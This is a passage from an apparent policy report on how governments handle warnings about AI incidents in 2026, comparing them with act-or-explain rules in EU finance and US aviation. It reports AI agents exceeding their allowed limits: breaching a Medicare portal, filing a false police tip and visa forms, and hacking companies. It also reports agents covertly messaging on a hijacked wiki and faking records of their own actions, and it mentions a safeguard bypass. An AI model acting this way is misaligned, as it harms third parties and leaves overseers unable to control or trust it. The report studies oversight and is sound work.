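The review's scope was narrow. Mission Local gives its period as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. METR described the transcripts as focused on the later dates, which may explain the difference. The reviewers agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were, how far the security failures went, or how well OpenAI investigated and repaired them. The review therefore left out the observation in May and why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the report but said that it barely dealt with OpenAI's "organizational failures". A subpoena or a lawsuit can be used to investigate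 those questions, but only long after the event.

### The wiki that nobody was watching

In the spring, other OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

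OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the AI Act's requirement to report without undue delay. They also cannot tell which deadline in the EU's code of practice applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage.

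In this case the office that could restrict the model was relying on the provider to notice behaviour that the provider had missed. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the reporting period starts only when the provider knows. Having more outside researchers able to look for such behaviour might have helped more. If anyone had recognised it in the spring, OpenAI would have known that its agents were seeking out places to communicate before they did so again in July.

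### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government has tabled in parliament.

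OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Detection therefore took up to 55 days and telling took at least 29 more, 84 in all. (Australian records date the breach to 19 June because of the time difference.)

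The email described a vulnerability and offered a briefing. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Services Australia's security team saw the message about 35 hours after it arrived, in its daily check of the inbox. The events after that were:

1. On 15 September the team confirmed the vulnerability and rated its impact "low". It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline the same evening.
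2. On 17 September the agency briefed the senior advisers of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, who asked for an urgent meeting.
3. On 19 September her office told the prime minister's office. The national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also learned of the breach that day.

The institute heard partly because someone in Gallagher's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved it, and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody had to tell the institute, but an official expected to have to explain any failure to do so. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that he had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. The day before, he had also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

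On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon accepted Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

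A named recipient with a duty to decide could have cut most of the 29 days and some of the nine that the news took to reach the prime minister's office, but none of the first 55. The benefit would have been modest because the agent had finished its work in June, though the vulnerability would have been open to other intruders for less time. OpenAI has also started notifying victims faster without a new law. It now does so before it fully understands an incident, and it alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. But it made this change under heavy public pressure, and it told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

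### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

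Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It also informed the White House. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it, but the department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

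The case might not count as a control incident under the federal definition, because it is unclear that the model broke any limit its operator had set. Anthropic's instructions did not cover what the model did. A mandated decision-maker could have saved at most nine of the 81 days, the time between discovery and notice, and there was nothing left to decide because the tip was already in a spam folder. Anthropic stopped the automated testing and added a further check. If the tip had reached a detective, the case would have been much more serious, and Anthropic would probably still have discovered it too late.

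### A tester that could only warn

Britain's AISI can warn about a model but cannot stop it. Before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model also involved in the attack. AISI found that such models were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. OpenAI included a chart of AISI's results in its disclosure and wrote that the breach implied these abilities apply in the real world.

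In August, AISI also reported unsanctioned actions by models in its own tests. This was a different kind of evidence because it came from a government tester rather than the company that sells the model.

When AISI finds a behaviour in its own tests, the behaviour is detected and reported to the government sooner, because the testers see it themselves and work for the government. This doesn't speed up the decision about how to respond. If the technology secretary had been required to respond to AISI's hacking results within a month, the response might have been a request that developers isolate such tests better, though it is unclear whether an American company would have complied.

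### The directive of June

The US government had already shown in June that it could act within a day. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. Anthropic could not comply quickly in any other way, so it switched off both models for every customer.

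A US official confirmed to the press that the Commerce Department issued the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic names the person who made the decision. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

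The government apparently acted after somebody shared with it a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argues that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

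This account comes from Anthropic, which had just lost the use of its best products, and the government may have had information that it did not want to put in a letter. Anthropic also acknowledges that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so the two sides disagree about how serious this one was. The company still wants government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

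The directive counts against any claim that nobody in the United States can stop a model, but it fits the narrower claim about mandated decision-makers quite well. Commerce had the power to act, and somebody told it, although nobody was obliged to. No rule required Commerce to decide or set a deadline for deciding, and it gave the company no written explanation for the order. A mandated office might have issued the same order on the same evening, but it would have owed someone its reasons, and Anthropic and its customers could then have judged whether the danger justified the disruption.

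The official response to the Hugging Face breach looks weak next to the response to a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. After the bypass, all users lost access to two models, while the breach led to questions, subpoenas and eventually a lawsuit. Part of the reason is that export controls suit a product with foreign customers better than a research model that nobody outside the company uses, and OpenAI said it had already deactivated that model and restricted access to it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, with its refusals reduced for the test. If a written rule had tied the response to the seriousness of the evidence, officials would at least have had to explain why the two cases ended so differently.

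### Cases that stay out of the record

These five cases are too few to give a typical delay, and the companies chose when to disclose most of what outsiders know about them. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as reported by IBTimes UK, the company had told state investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public, about a third, by the time the state sued. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven.

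The known cases also come largely from searches that followed a single event. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the same incident. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on a review that reaches back to November 2025. A developer that has not searched its logs has no incidents to report, and would look safer than one that has. Average detection times are also biased downward, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

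Australia is the only one of the five with a published set of government documents about what officials did after they heard. The emails confirm when OpenAI's message arrived and how long it stayed in the inbox, but the date OpenAI first knew about the breach still comes from OpenAI.

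## Appeals to the White House, Congress and other governments in 2026

Each of the earlier cases began with something a particular model had done, so officials could at least ask which law covered it. In September 2026, people who had built some of the most capable models warned that AI development as a whole was becoming too dangerous. These were strategic warnings, with no single model to switch off and no date by which the harm would happen, and no law or procedure required any particular person to respond.

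### The warnings of September

Jacob Coxon quit the AI industry on 8 September after three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to develop more powerful models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed the idea within hours.

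Amodei and Altman could each have slowed their own company without asking anyone, but Anthropic argues in its policy that a developer who stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. If that is right, the warning had to reach someone who could bind every developer. The two men briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The council can make decisions that bind all member states, but the United States and China can each veto them, and no member had to respond to the briefing.

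Carson (2026), president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress in *The people building the most powerful AI* to require companies to report incidents during internal training and testing and to keep the logs. He also asked for guaranteed access for independent auditors, alongside government examiners, and binding standards for high-risk internal tests. He pointed out that METR and Redwood Research had reviewed the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within limits it set.

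On 15 September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and asked for laws to strengthen oversight, security and transparency, according to MeriTalk. They relied on the METR and Redwood review, which had found agents faking records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though on a small scale. They also objected that the public learned only what companies chose to report.

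The ten members appealed to Speaker Johnson, who largely controls which bills the House votes on. But he did not have to schedule a vote or explain why he had not.

### The replies from Washington

President Trump answered on 14 September, writing on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". MeriTalk reports that he also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could benefit China.

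Johnson had told CNN the day before that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He thought lawmakers should not panic and should treat AI as they had earlier technologies. He proposed that Congress meet the companies' leaders, an idea he had raised with Trump. But a fellow Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the administration of "looking the other way". He demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Their party did not agree on the safeguards. Senator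 Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting.

Grønning and Stenslie count a conscious and informed decision to do nothing as a response. By that standard Trump responded within two days, though whether his decision was informed is less clear. Nobody had to show him the evidence first, and he did not have to explain how he had weighed it. Schumer was asking for a briefing because senators lacked some of the same evidence.

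The June directive to Anthropic showed that Trump's claim about existing authority is partly right, but export controls do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

The argument about China applies much more strongly to a pause than to a duty to report. If American companies stop training and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks. Requiring a company to tell the government within days that an agent has escaped uses almost no computing power and doesn't by itself delay any model. It could lead to a delay only if officials ordered one, and they could consider the race with China first.

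Some people who care about the AI race also want federal rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who signed the House letter, thinks federal standards would help the United States keep its lead, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a law that forced companies to protect their weights would help the United States stay ahead. He offers no proof of theft, but the argument requires only a serious risk of it.

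### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
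2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce these promises directly. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories agreed only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. If a company publicly claimed to have an auditor and had none, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat the claim as deceptive, as it has with broken privacy policies, but nobody has tested this approach on the accord.

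Under the accord, warnings go to a committee of the company's own board. The committee would be told about problems and could stop the company's work, so it meets the first two parts of the four-part test, but it has no deadline and answers to shareholders. The companies did not promise to tell the government anything. Their existing policies already provided for much of what the accord contains, although a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor would be an improvement at any company that lacks one.

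Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. The law firm also notes that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that followed Amodei's advice and slowed down together could therefore be sued, but a statute could remove that risk.

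### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The members include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

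The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it must give Trump a report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to Hindustan Times, the report's subjects include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes that the force examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards.

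At that meeting the force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael was assigned to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord.

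### A test case in October

The force had already dealt with its first incident. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and another in May. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios report, says the force called reporting and repairing such incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The force's leaders added that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

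According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton later said that the force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch its systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic told the force that the activity had stopped. The episode shows that senior officials can get a company's attention without a statute. Anthropic also had good reason to cooperate, because a government order had cut it off from its foreign customers four months earlier.

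But no law backed the duty the force had announced. The force's statement set no penalties, as the Polish broadcaster RMF FM's site points out in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (RMF24). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. It also reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

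Clayton and these writers also disagree about who is liable. Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Fischer and Presta think companies are mostly not responsible at present, because federal hacking law requires intent. Kupor has pointed instead to product liability laws, under which victims could sue. Lawsuits would compensate people after a loss and give companies a reason to be careful, but they would not give officials any power to act on a warning.

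### Adviser or decision-maker?

On 12 November, members of the force met to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for AI companies' incident reports. CNA calls the force "a group of advisers", which seems accurate.

Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor can recommend, ask and warn in public. Ferguson's commission can take a company to court, but it would do so under its own powers. None of the four runs the Commerce Department, which issued June's directive. The force is more senior than Richard Clarke was in 2001 and has direct access to the president. Like him, though, it can convene agencies but cannot command them.

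Unlike most recipients of AI warnings, the force has a deadline. It must report to the president by February, five months after the September warnings. The deadline covers only the force's advice, and Trump does not have to accept or reject the recommendations or give reasons. No time limit applies if a company tells the force that an agent has escaped.

Clayton argues in his defence that the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat". He expects oversight to grow out of candid discussion with the companies, which would keep officials informed without holding up development. He has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as a model. Kupor insists that the government will not just wait for companies to say they have done their work. According to MeriTalk, he suggests that independent auditors report to company boards, while officials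 could still check compliance and bring enforcement cases.

Two House Democrats are unconvinced. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts says the force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey doubts that it will produce concrete protections. Trahan's objection seems more important. The financial regulators Clayton admires can have candid conversations with banks partly because the law lets them inspect a bank's records when a conversation goes badly. A future president could also abolish the force without Congress.

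Clayton's position combines two jobs that Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep apart, assessing a threat and responding to it. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the agencies that would warn of a foreign theft or an AI-enabled attack, and as chair of the force he now helps shape the response. He will hear warnings sooner than most officials. But the force also has to consider the costs of regulation, and weighing those costs may tempt an assessor to underestimate a danger.

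### A warning about codes

On 2 December the national cyber director's office, NSA and CISA published a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications and payments. American AI companies had told them about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies examined the findings with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They urged government and industry to upgrade their cryptography faster, and said they expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar abilities eventually.

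This is the best example in 2026 of the government receiving, assessing and publicly answering a strategic warning about AI without any statute requiring it to. It counts against the view that warnings fail without a mandated decision-maker. But conditions were favourable, because NSA has long experience of codes and telling the government embarrassed nobody. A company would be much less comfortable reporting that its own agent had broken into a hospital. The agencies also set no timetable for the upgrades and did not say which codes were affected, so a bank can ignore the warning without breaking any rule.

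### The Justice Department and the channel with China

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities, drafts guidance for prosecutors and acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. Two senior officials chair it, and the FBI takes part.

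Prosecutors can get warrants and bring charges, so the task force is closer to enforcement powers than Clayton's group is. But it is supposed to receive information about investigations from prosecutors when it asks, not reports of danger from companies. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI unlawfully. An agent that acts against its developer's instructions does not fit that list well. Bracewell also thinks the notification requirement may slow investigations, although the memo does not appear to require the task force's approval.

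The task force has also absorbed a group formed in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. As of December, mandatory reporting of AI incidents in the United States rests on those state laws. The officials who coordinate the federal response could therefore end up trying to remove the main legal duty to report before Congress has replaced it.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, Axios and Reuters reported. The two governments also agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI. The channel could matter a great deal if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim's government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But it would only help the governments inform each other. Each would still have to choose a response, and neither can order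 the other's companies to act.

| Recipient | Who must tell it | What it can do | When it must decide | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committees under the accord | Company teams and auditors, by voluntary promise | Stop the company's own work | No date | Shareholders |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody by law, though it demands prompt notice | Recommend action, press companies in public | Report due in 120 days; no date for a single warning | The president and his chief of staff |
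| Justice Department task force | Prosecutors, when it asks | Coordinate cases, recommend priorities | No date | The attorney general |
| US-China channel | Terms not public | Carry messages | No date | Each government separately |
| Congress | Nobody, apart from regular reports | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, pass laws | No date | Voters |

### Why Congress is slow to answer a warning

When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections. Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, 113 days after Amodei's essay. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)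 described consensus as elusive.

Responsibility is also scattered, so Thompson's problem of many hands arises before anyone has received a warning. AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and a different committee handles each. Moran's incident-reporting bill went to Energy and Commerce, while his and Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security. Jeffries, who should become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

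The president can also veto a bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Trump opposes binding rules, so a strong bill would probably need that many votes.

More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to respond quickly, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and inform Congress. This might get information to legislators faster, but the group would still depend on people choosing to talk to it and could not order anyone to act.

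Legislating slowly has some advantages. If Congress had written a law in July, before outside reviewers corrected OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach, the law might have addressed the wrong behaviour. A legislature is a reasonable recipient for a forecast that leaves years to prepare, as the Norwegian lawmakers were when they gave their government powers over foreign takeovers, but it acts too slowly to deal with an agent that has already escaped.

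### What only a statute can do

The president could create part of a mandated decision-maker without Congress, for example by ordering the Commerce Department to rule on every incident report within two weeks. Biden took a step in this direction with an October 2023 executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

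A statute is much harder to undo. Congress can require every developer in the country to report, give an office the power to stop a model, set a deadline and let a court enforce it. States can do this within their own borders, and three have started to, but no state can direct a federal agency. Congress can also oversee the office afterwards, which would help with the fourth part of the test.

Even without a new law, Congress can collect information. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas, partly to ask whether staffing changes have weakened the federal testing centre, CAISSI. Wiblin would ask the companies which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have left embarrassing test results unpublished. He also suggests adding money for CAISSI to the annual defence bill, which presidents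 find hard to veto, and having senators question nominees for AI-related posts. These measures would make warnings easier to check and give CAISSI more staff to check them, but would not require anyone to decide how to respond.

### The November election and the bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the result. This is compatible with the poll, since people can care about an issue without voting mainly because of it.

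If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need votes from four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and from 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a strong standalone bill is unlikely to get that much support for now, but he sees signs that milder measures might, including mandatory incident reporting to Congress, protection for whistleblowers and shutdown powers.

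The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest of the bills to creating a decision-maker, because it would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown power. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have chosen as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass the bill before January.

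The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act together in July but now disagree about it. The original bill would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws, widen incident reporting and let a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Vedomosti reports that he hopes the House will pass a version before January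 that gives the federal testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

A reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) observes that Democrats have a reason to wait, because they will have more votes in January and could then ask for stronger safeguards. Waiting may well get them a better law, but state laws would remain the main source of the duty to report for longer.

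Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed much broader rules. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The proposal has little chance of surviving a veto.

All these proposals would give officials more information or more power. As their sponsors and reporters describe them, none would make an official decide by a set date what to do about a warning. The EU does require this after a qualified alert. Adding such a deadline would be much less contentious than the fight over state laws, because it would bind officials, not companies.

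Wiblin expects that only another event as shocking as the Hugging Face breach will change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. He thinks the legislators who take up the subject then will know less about it than those working on it now, and that the public may want to punish the companies. He therefore urges people to draft good legislation while there is still time to think. If a draft already named the office, its powers and its deadline, Congress would not have to settle those questions in the week after a disaster.

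## Warning systems in finance, aviation, health and disasters

Some other fields already have the kind of duty to respond that the American AI bills lack. Financial authorities in the European Union must follow certain recommendations or justify not following them, and the US transportation secretary must answer accident investigators within 90 days. Governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks but may ignore its advice. When scientists warned officials in Colombia in 1985, the officials had no deadline for a decision.

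### Act or explain in European finance

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the global financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It cannot give orders to a bank or a government. When it identifies a significant risk, it must issue a warning and, where appropriate, recommend a remedy. The regulation, as EUR-Lex, the EU's online law collection, gives it, sets out what happens after a recommendation:

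1. The ESRB sends it to whoever should act, such as a member state, a supervisor or the European Commission, with a timeline for the response. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, receive copies.
2. The recipient tells those institutions and the ESRB what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction".
3. If the ESRB decides that the recipient has neither followed the recommendation nor adequately justified its inaction, it informs the recipient, the Parliament and the Council.
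4. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that decision, and the recipient can ask to take part in the discussion.

The ESRB's rule is the best-known example of an act-or-explain rule. It covers only recommendations, so nobody has to reply to an ESRB warning issued without one. The AI Office must deal with an alert from its scientific panel within two weeks, a much shorter deadline than the ESRB's, but the ESRB's rule is stricter about giving reasons.

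Small teams of officials grade the replies, and no official grades their own authority. A recipient that acts gets one of five grades, from fully compliant to non-compliant. A recipient that doesn't act is graded on whether it sufficiently explained why. The teams convert the grades into numbers, and a sufficient explanation scores 1, the same as full compliance.

Most recipients get high grades for compliance. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (January 2026) covers a recommendation that national authorities share information about branches of foreign banks. All 31 authorities passed, but only four had acted on the sharing itself. The other 27 had adequately explained why they had not. Most of the 27 had no important foreign branches or already had the information they needed, so their inaction may have been sensible. But the high grades are weak evidence of whether they would share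 information in a crisis. Whenever the assessors gave a low first grade and asked for more explanation, the recipient's grade went up.

The European Commission did much worse over money market funds, which take cash from companies and other investors and lend it for short periods. Some of these funds keep their share price almost constant, so investors treat them like bank deposits and may all try to withdraw at once when they get nervous. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that the Commission propose stricter laws, and gave it until the end of 2023 to report. The Commission replied that ending the stable price would remove a feature investors valued and radically change the market. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2025) answered that the resemblance to deposits was the danger. On another point, the Commission had accepted that there was a weakness but neither acted nor justified its inaction.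 The assessors found the Commission "materially non-compliant", with three of the four parts of the recommendation insufficiently explained.

That judgement appeared more than three years after the recommendation, and the Commission did not change its mind. The Brussels Times' *EU highlights cautious approach to liquidity amid money market fund growth* reports that the Commission has since said the rules have "continued to function well overall". The act-or-explain rule has made both sides' reasons public, so outsiders can compare them, but it has not yet led to the law the ESRB wanted.

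Authorities can also receive a good compliance grade before anybody knows whether their arrangements work. The ESRB wanted financial authorities to have, by January 2025, a system for coordinating their response to a major cyberattack. According to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (June 2026), the three European supervisory authorities were "largely compliant" in analysing the obstacles to such a system. The assessors also noted that the analysis was mostly theoretical, because the authorities had held few exercises and had little experience of real incidents.

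### Ninety days to answer in aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones, but it can't make rules for airlines. That power belongs mainly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made the board independent of the department in the 1970s so that investigators could criticise the regulator. Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation between assessing a missile threat and responding to it.

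Under federal law, the transportation secretary must answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the answer. The board then rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable.

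By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations over the decades. This is limited evidence that the 90-day rule works, because the figure includes airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which mostly have no such duty. The board's reputation and the crash behind each recommendation may explain more of its success than the deadline does.

The FAA's decision not to require child seats shows what a reasoned refusal can look like. After a 1989 crash in Sioux City, Iowa, killed a baby whose mother had been holding him, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that small children have their own restraints rather than travel on an adult's lap. In 2005 the FAA declined to require this. It argued that some families would drive rather than pay for another seat, and that more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the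 air. The board disagreed. Anyone could check the FAA's argument by estimating how many families would switch to driving.

The deadline is only for responding to a recommendation, not for carrying it out. In December 1996, five months after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed all 230 people on board, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to make fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA issued its final rule in July 2008.

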